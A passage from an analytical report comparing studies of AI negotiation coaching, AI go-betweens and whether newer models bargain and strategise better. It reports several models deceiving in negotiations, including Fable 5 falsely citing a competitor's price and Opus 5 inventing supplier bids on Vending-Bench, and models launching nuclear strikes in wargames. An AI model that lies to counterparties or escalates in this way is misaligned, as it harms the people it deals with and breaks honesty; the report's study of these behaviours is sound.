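AI can also help people before the talks begin. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) studied 267 people as they prepared to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Some used Trucey, an AI coach that gives advice based on negotiation theory and then plays the boss in a rehearsal. Others used ordinary ChatGPT or read a handbook containing the same theory.

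The handbook did better than Trucey on psychological empowerment, which covers feelings such as competence and having an impact. Average scores rose by 0.26 with the handbook and by 0.04 with either Trucey or ChatGPT. For ease of use, the handbook was rated 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 79 and Trucey 74. Trucey reduced fear of the negotiation by 0.19 on a five-point scale and the handbook reduced it by 0.10, a difference that could easily be chance. ChatGPT increased fear by 0.14.

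In Duddu and colleagues' interviews with 15 other people, interviewees said the AI's guidance was wordy and fragmented, while the handbook let readers see everything and go back over it. That helps someone preparing for a difficult meeting. However, nobody in the experiment went on to negotiate, so it can't show who would have got the raise. Someone who feels less empowered after a hard rehearsal may have a more accurate idea of how the negotiation will go.

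Another coaching experiment, described in conference abstracts published by the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, did measure performance. It tested ACE, an AI coach that looks for specific mistakes in a person's negotiation. People negotiated twice, and those who got ACE's feedback in between performed significantly better than those who got no feedback or a different kind. Feedback on a person's own mistakes may be more useful than general advice, which the person still has to apply.

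The largest reported gains come from a 2024 experiment by Rana with 120 executives. NegoAI's podcast episode about the research, *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, reports improvements of 40% to 48% for individuals who used a language model and 84% for joint results. Rana also promotes AI systems for sales and procurement teams in the episode, and so has a commercial interest in reporting large gains.

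The study's design is another reason for caution. The executives had two and a half hours of training in using AI for negotiation, then used it mainly to prepare and could consult it during one three-minute break. Some of the improvement may come from the training, unless those without AI had an equally long course. The 120 participants negotiated one-to-one, so there were only 60 negotiations, which Rana divided between pairs with no AI, pairs where one side had it and pairs where both did.

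The assisted executives' individual gains also seem to be measured against their opponents' results. If so, a 48% gain means a split of about 60 to 40, roughly what GPT-5 achieved when it bought property from business students. The joint improvement of 84% is possible only if unassisted pairs captured no more than 54% of the available gain. The chip traders captured about that share, but pairs of business students captured 87% in a job negotiation. The experiment suggests that AI preparation can help, but its percentages don't reliably show how much.

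### When the same advice helps some people and hurts others

Averages can hide large differences between users, and *Not My Truce* (2026) criticises research on AI coaching for focusing on whether it works on average. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a field experiment in Kenya on 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothes shops. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the others received business training guides from the International Labour Organization.

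On average, the assistant made no clear difference to revenues and profits over about two and a half months. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well gained more than 15%. The estimates for each group are less certain than the overall result. In an earlier version of the paper, Otis and colleagues put the weaker businesses' loss at about 8%.

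The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, struggling owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can lose money without fixing what is wrong with the business. More successful owners tended to choose suggestions that suited their circumstances.

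A simple calculation shows how a good adviser can do harm. Suppose a minister acting alone makes the right choice with probability h, and the adviser recommends the right choice with probability q. The minister follows good advice with probability g and bad advice with probability b, and otherwise relies on personal judgment. If that judgment is equally reliable whether the advice is good or bad, then:

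Change in the chance of a right choice = q × g × (1 − h) − (1 − q) × b × h

The first part covers the times when good advice saves the minister from a mistake, and the second the times when bad advice replaces a choice that would have been right. If the minister is right 60% of the time alone and the adviser is right 70% of the time, the results are:

| How the minister uses the advice | Follows good advice | Follows bad advice | Right choices |
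|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Follows all of it | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Selects well | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Selects badly | 50% | 90% | 58% |

A minister who picks the wrong advice to follow ends up worse off than with no adviser, even though the adviser is the better strategist. Bad advice can be easier to follow than good advice. For example, cutting prices takes an afternoon, and a minister would rather be told to stand firm than to apologise.

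Delegating the decision gives the same 70% as following all of the advice. That helps people who are bad at choosing which advice to follow but hurts those who are good at it, so the delegate's apparent success with hurried chip traders is a weak argument for delegating everything to AI. A trial on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, should help to show whether people improve AI advice when they change it. Under the registered plan, *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026), 100 buyers contact 2,000 sellers and try to get a lower price. They bargain alone with a quarter of the sellers and get only information from the AI for another quarter. For the other two quarters, the AI also writes the messages, and buyers can edit them in one of the two.

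The registry lists no results yet. With 500 sellers in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 9 percentage points in how often sellers make concessions, assuming a baseline rate of about half.

Strong performers do not always benefit most from advice. Someone who is right 80% of the time without help gains only about 5 points from the adviser in the table by choosing well which advice to follow, while the minister who starts at 60% gains 20. The difference in Kenya must therefore reflect a large difference in how well people chose or carried out the advice.

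Weaker Diplomacy players seem to have benefited a good deal from AI advice. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*) adapted Cicero, an AI that had beaten most human players, to suggest moves and messages. In a dozen games, its advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes do better than them. Even reading the advice without following it could help.

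A dozen games is a small sample, but a plausible reason for the contrast with Kenya is that Cicero has information about the whole board and suggests exact orders that a novice can copy. The business assistant had only the information that owners gave it, and they still had to work out how to apply its suggestions.

Better models should reduce the damage from bad selection. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, even the minister who selects badly would make the right choice 76% of the time. The Kenyan experiment used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so a repeat with a 2026 model might find that struggling businesses gain too. But even a more capable model can't take account of facts it hasn't been given.

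### A go-between for both sides

An AI can also assist both sides at once. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web address in pairs. In some pairs that reached a deal, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

Negotiators can more safely be honest once they have a deal. A buyer who urgently needs the address for a product launch will hide the urgency while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can admit the deadline and perhaps find that the seller wants to finish quickly too.

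Both sides accepted the AI's version in 65 of 75 pairs. It almost never changed the price, but it added terms that few of the original deals covered, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in pairs that had no go-between.

Yang and Nyarko treat the high acceptance rate as evidence that the AI regularly found deals that were better for at least one side and worse for neither. That is plausible, but people may also accept sensible-sounding clauses that make no real difference, and nobody scored the value of the deals. Some of the extra satisfaction may also come from the attentive interview, which the other pairs did not get.

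Yang and Nyarko cite a study of an older online system that offered to improve inefficient deals. Of 163 pairs with such a deal, only 52 took up the offer and 21 ended up with a better one. Users had to state their preferences as numbers before the talks, then reopen the negotiation with each other to improve the deal. With GPT-4.1, people only had to talk about what they wanted and answer yes or no.

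An AI go-between could help the minister and the rebel leader after they agree on half of the cut, for example by finding out that the leader cares most about who announces it. But the two will negotiate again next year, so a secret they reveal now could hurt them later. The rebels would also want to know who runs the AI, since they would be foolish to confide in one that belongs to the finance ministry.

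### Comparing the trials

| Trial | People and task | AI | Comparison | Main result | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Choose Your Agent* | 243 people trading chips | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Earlier games without AI | Group gains up 8.4 points with the delegate, but uncertain; little change with the others | Unclear; players who made all their own offers in delegate games scored slightly more than those who delegated |
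| NegoAI | 120 executives in business talks | Language models | Executives without AI | Gains of 40% to 48% for individuals and 84% for pairs, but the design is doubtful | When only one side had AI, that side |
| Duddu and colleagues | 267 people preparing to negotiate with a boss | Trucey, ChatGPT | A handbook | Handbook better for empowerment; Trucey better than ChatGPT for fear | Handbook readers, on empowerment |
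| Otis and colleagues | 640 Kenyan business owners | GPT-4 | Training guides | No clear average effect | Businesses already doing well |
| Gu and colleagues | Diplomacy players in 12 games | Cicero | Players with different kinds of advice | Some of the advice helped | Novices benefited; no clear ranking |
| Yang and Nyarko | 344 people selling or buying a web address | GPT-4.1 | Pairs who kept their first deal | Satisfaction up 0.74 on a seven-point scale | Unclear; men and women accepted at similar rates |

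Only the Kenyan experiment measured results in people's real work. That experiment and the handbook study were the only two to compare AI with good written material, and neither found a clear overall advantage for AI. A ministry that already has experienced staff and well-organised briefings may therefore gain less from AI than a comparison with unaided people would suggest.

### When the other side knows about the AI

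The players in *Choose Your Agent* could not tell when an opponent was using AI. Politicians may not be able to keep their use of AI secret, and disclosing it could hurt them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human.

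In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Opponents left them out of more deals, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, they first offered an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI.

The gap was nearly the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent (16 pence per round) or as acting for a person (15 pence). People evidently gave little weight to the idea that a human would bear the loss. The gap also showed no clear sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners.

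Private help seems to provoke less of a reaction. In *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation* (Bahmani, 2026), some negotiators learned that their opponent had used AI for training or assistance. Knowing this had no overall effect on results, although women who knew tended to do somewhat worse. Bahmani had expected gender stereotypes to explain any such difference, but the data did not support this.

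For a minister in a three-party coalition, this is a reason to use AI for advice but send a person to the talks. If the minister sent an agent and the other two parties sent people, those people might offer the agent less or settle without it. The penalty might mostly disappear if all three parties sent agents, since groups labelled entirely as AI earned only about 5% less than groups labelled entirely as human.

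## Has strategic competence improved from one model generation to the next?

The more often a model's advice is right, the less it matters if a finance minister is bad at choosing among its suggestions. So it would help to know whether newer models are better at strategy, or only at math and coding. We can't tell from most published scores, because the older and newer models played different games against different opponents.

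### What a valid comparison needs

To measure progress, researchers have to give old and new models the same task, scaffold and opponents, and score them the same way. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) does most of this for business cases, which have no opponent, by putting the same 615 questions to four OpenAI models. With partial credit, the average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. With credit only for complete answers, the score rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4, which still failed to answer more than half the questions completely.

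The researchers chose OpenAI's models partly because they could still access all four. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't run it on new tests.

Comparisons between model generations also depend on the settings used. In the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, Llama 2 ran at a temperature of 0.5 and the other models at 1.0. When Elbaum and Panter reran part of that game with a single model, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 cut its average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.96. A researcher who tested an old model at 1.0 and a new model at 0.5 could report a large improvement where there was none.

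### What an Elo rating leaves out

Many leaderboards rank models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If player A's rating is D points higher than player B's, A's expected score against B, counting a draw as half a win, is:

Expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. A lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

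A new model rated 100 points above its predecessor tends to beat it, but both could be very weak by human standards. If an expert joined the leaderboard and won 95% of games against the top model, the expert's rating would be about 510 points higher than that model's. Readers could not have inferred that gap from the models' ratings alone.

The research group Epoch AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the strategy card game Earthborne Rangers. All three scored far below an expert human, who scores 20 out of 21, and they did not improve over 30 playthroughs even though they could take notes. Ranking the models only against each other would have identified the best of the three without showing how far they all fell short of the expert.

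Some negotiation tests also use a fixed standard. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargain with simulated suppliers. Accepting the first quote scores 0.50. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811, and no model got prices down to the suppliers' costs. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compares each negotiator with an ideal one that knows everything about the other side. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a deal 98% of the time but obtained 74% of the ideal negotiator's gain. Researchers could measure absolute progress by running next year's models on either test.

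### Successive models in PieArena

PieArena, the set of business school negotiations, tested several models from the same developers under the same conditions. These are the results without a scaffold:

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation of its own deal's value | 5.4% | 99.6% | 100% | 15.3% | 93.5% |
| Joint surplus in completed deals with a copy of itself | 80.5% | 96.0% | 92.4% | 85.4% | 94.3% |
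| The same, counting failed talks as zero | 72% | 91% | 88% | 81% | 85% |
| Skill rating against other models | −0.07 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| False claims per 100 messages | 33 | 23 | 34 | 16 | 11 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 calculate far more accurately than GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. This probably has more to do with reasoning than with age, because the newer models work through a problem at length before answering and the older ones do not. OpenAI's o4-mini, which also reasons first, came out in the same week as GPT-4.1 and calculated correctly 96% of the time.

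Bargaining did not improve as much as arithmetic. GPT-5.2 never miscalculated and GPT-4.1 nearly always did, but based on their ratings, GPT-5.2 would take only about 52% of the surplus in a negotiation between them, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Grok 4 was no better than Grok 3 at claiming a share of the surplus.

GPT-5.2 was also a weaker bargainer than GPT-5, which came out four months earlier. Based on the ratings, GPT-5 would take about 55% of the surplus when bargaining against GPT-5.2. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the single-price exercise, where GPT-5 would take 59%. The two models were almost level when the bargaining covered several issues.

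The joint surplus figures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's average was 3.6 points below GPT-5's, a gap that could be due to chance, since each model completed only 19 deals. The improvements from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4 are too large to be due to chance. But each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so the opponent improved along with the player. Grok 4's lead over Grok 3 also shrinks from 9 points to 4 when failed talks count as zero.

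A recently released model was not necessarily good at every kind of negotiation. Without a scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, created less joint surplus than the student pairs did. But it had the highest rating of the 13 models in negotiations over several issues, and the third lowest in those over price alone. Zhu and colleagues tested no earlier version of Opus, so these results can't show whether Anthropic's models had improved.

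### A study that found no improvement

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, conclude that models' ability to negotiate does not improve as the models get better. They had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. They ran 100 negotiations with each model playing both sides and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people had negotiated over the same house.

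To describe how offers moved, they fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer in round x, a sets how quickly the negotiator concedes, b is half the total movement, c sets when most of the movement happens, and d is what they call the anchor. These are the medians for negotiations in ordinary language:

| | People | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | o4-mini |
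|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final price | $230,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,500 | $226,300 |
| Buyer's anchor | $230,500 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Seller's anchor | $229,500 | $227,000 | $228,000 | $227,500 | $226,500 |

People settled in the middle, but every model's buyer was anchored at the lowest price the seller could accept, and two of the models usually settled there. The results were nearly the same when the negotiators could exchange only numbers. People also used more varied tactics. Asking questions and listening made up 30% of their strategies and less than 5% of any model's. o4-mini invented a rival offer or another alternative 7% of the time, GPT-4.1 nano 5% and people 3%.

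Shah and colleagues treat the anchors as opening positions, but d is the centre of the fitted curve, not its start. The human figures show this, since a buyer who opened at $230,500 would be offering more than a seller who opened at $229,500 was asking. The models' extreme anchors may come partly from their instructions. The paper prints two complete buyer's prompts, one for a strong bargaining position and one for a weak one, and both set a "target price" of $225,000, the seller's minimum.

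The rigidity index estimates how much of the negotiation a player spends holding firm. The buyer played by GPT-4.1 mini scored almost zero, compared with 0.64 for human buyers, and Shah and colleagues suggest that it was too compliant. Yet this buyer typically got the house for the lowest possible price. The seller, also played by GPT-4.1 mini, was the one that failed, because it often revealed its minimum price early, against its instructions.

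### Did the models notice who had the power?

Shah and colleagues then varied the two sides' bargaining power. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no hurry, while a weak one needed to sell in a recession. A strong buyer was looking for an investment and had other options, while a weak one had young children, a cramped apartment and no other house in view. The price should be higher with a strong seller or a weak buyer. These are the median prices when the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood:

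| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | $225,000 | $232,500 | $235,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $225,000 | $232,500 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $225,000 | $230,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $225,000 | $233,800 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

Two of the models settled at the same price every time. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $8,700 more than the confident one. Only with GPT-4.1 mini did the price move in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed.

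This looks like poor judgment, but the prompts make the result hard to interpret. Both the strong and the weak seller were told to refuse anything below $225,000, so their walk-away value was the same despite their different circumstances. Time pressure should still have mattered, but the study has no human results for these scenarios, so it can't show that people would have adapted better.

### Why the two studies disagree

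The evidence is too limited to support the claim that better models don't negotiate better. Three of the four models came out in the same week of April 2025, and all four are small. Only GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini are different generations of the same kind of model, and both typically settled at $225,000.

The design could hardly have detected an improvement anyway, because when a model negotiates with itself over a single price, any gain as the buyer is an equal loss as the seller. Its average gain is therefore always $5,000, however well it negotiates. The final price shows which role the model favours, and splitting the difference is a human habit rather than proof of skill.

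PieArena avoids this problem by having different models play each other in both roles. It also includes exercises where a good deal enlarges the surplus, and it tested much larger models that had first passed a screening. o4-mini, the only model in both studies, did badly in both, coming 12th of 13 in PieArena's overall ranking without scaffolds. The findings are compatible if small models are poor negotiators and the best large ones are good. PieArena also lends some support to Shah and colleagues' pessimism, since GPT-5.2 was no better at claiming a share than GPT-5, and Grok 4 was no better than Grok 3.

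### Escalation, deception and wording

A few studies have tested successive models in the same wargame, but the models are old. GPT-4 was less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' games that began in peace, but in the Taiwan wargame, GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts' choices less often than GPT-3.5 did.

No study compares the strategic competence of the 2026 models with that of their predecessors. Payne, Solopova and colleagues, and Adl and Williams each tested one model per developer, as did Jensen and colleagues in their nuclear benchmark. Jensen and colleagues' earlier benchmark covered older models but asked different questions.

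Comparing results across studies doesn't reliably show whether newer models are better, because the game can affect the results more than the model does. GPT-5.2 always launched in the English version of the game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, but hardly ever recommended a strike when Jensen and colleagues asked. If those results had been attributed to an older model and its successor, the difference would have looked like a dramatic change between generations.

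Deception has risen and fallen across model generations. In PieArena, false claims fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and rose again with GPT-5.2. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year and haggles with suppliers. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used deceptive negotiating tactics, Opus 4.8 largely avoided them, and Fable 5 used them again. Fable 5 falsely told one supplier that a competitor was quoting a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 then invented supplier bids while making a record average of $11,182 in the competitive version.

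These are changes in how the models tend to behave, and they don't show whether the models have become better at deceiving. A model that stops lying to suppliers may have lost the ability, or its developer may have trained it not to lie.

Nobody seems to have measured whether models' sensitivity to wording is declining, but it was still present in early 2026. When Alpha was losing the contest over oranium, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs in English and 43% in Japanese. GPT-5.2 was far more consistent across languages, but only because it launched in almost every run.

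### How far behind are the tests?

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on any of these wargames, Diplomacy set-ups or negotiation exercises. The newest model in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark is Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February (*DPrivBench*, 2026). The model was about six months old when the benchmark appeared in August and is now more than nine months old. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, also appeared in August, and its flagship models included Gemini 3 Pro, which was then nine months old.

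Studies can appear soon after the release of the model they test. Adl and Williams published their Greenland game in May, using Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released in April. But that model is now almost eight months old, and nobody seems to have repeated the game with its successors.

Vending-Bench is the closest thing to a running record of progress across model generations. Its second version tests every model on the same simulated year and averages five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. But the score reflects stock control, pricing and staying organised for a year as well as negotiation, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better bargaining.

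Tests of office work cover newer models than tests of strategy do. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a spreadsheet benchmark from November, includes models available in September. A version of Gemini 4 succeeded on 38.3% of its attempts, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If strategic skill has improved at a similar rate, the published results from wargames and negotiations are far below what current models can do. But strategic skill may not have improved that quickly, since GPT-5.2 calculated perfectly and still bargained worse than GPT-5.

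Researchers could fill this gap with existing tests. Zhu and colleagues have published their code, Jensen and colleagues have published their prompts and answers, and the Diplomacy harness by Duffy and colleagues can run any language model. A team could run the newest models through all three tests, using GPT-5 or another older model that is still available as a baseline.

### Which skills have improved?

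Models have improved most clearly on tasks where researchers can check answers by calculation, against a marking scheme or against later events. This pattern may reflect how developers train models, or only which tests researchers find easy to repeat.

| Skill | Best comparison between generations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating what a deal is worth | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, and Grok 3 to Grok 4, in PieArena | Clear improvement |
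| Analysing a business case | Four OpenAI models on the same questions | Clear improvement |
| Forecasting events | ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests | Clear improvement |
| Predicting experimental results | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one study | Clear improvement up to GPT-4; later studies used other methods |
| Creating joint gains | PieArena | Mixed: large gains up to GPT-5, none with GPT-5.2 |
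| Claiming a share of the surplus | PieArena | Mixed: GPT-5 ahead of both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 |
| Honesty in bargaining | PieArena and Vending-Bench | Mixed: better, then worse again |
| Restraint in a crisis | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in two wargames | No trend data for recent models |
| Playing Diplomacy | An undated ranking with unexplained scores | No reliable trend data |
| Giving the same advice when the wording changes | None | No trend data |
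| Bargaining among several parties, or advising a political leader | None | No trend data |
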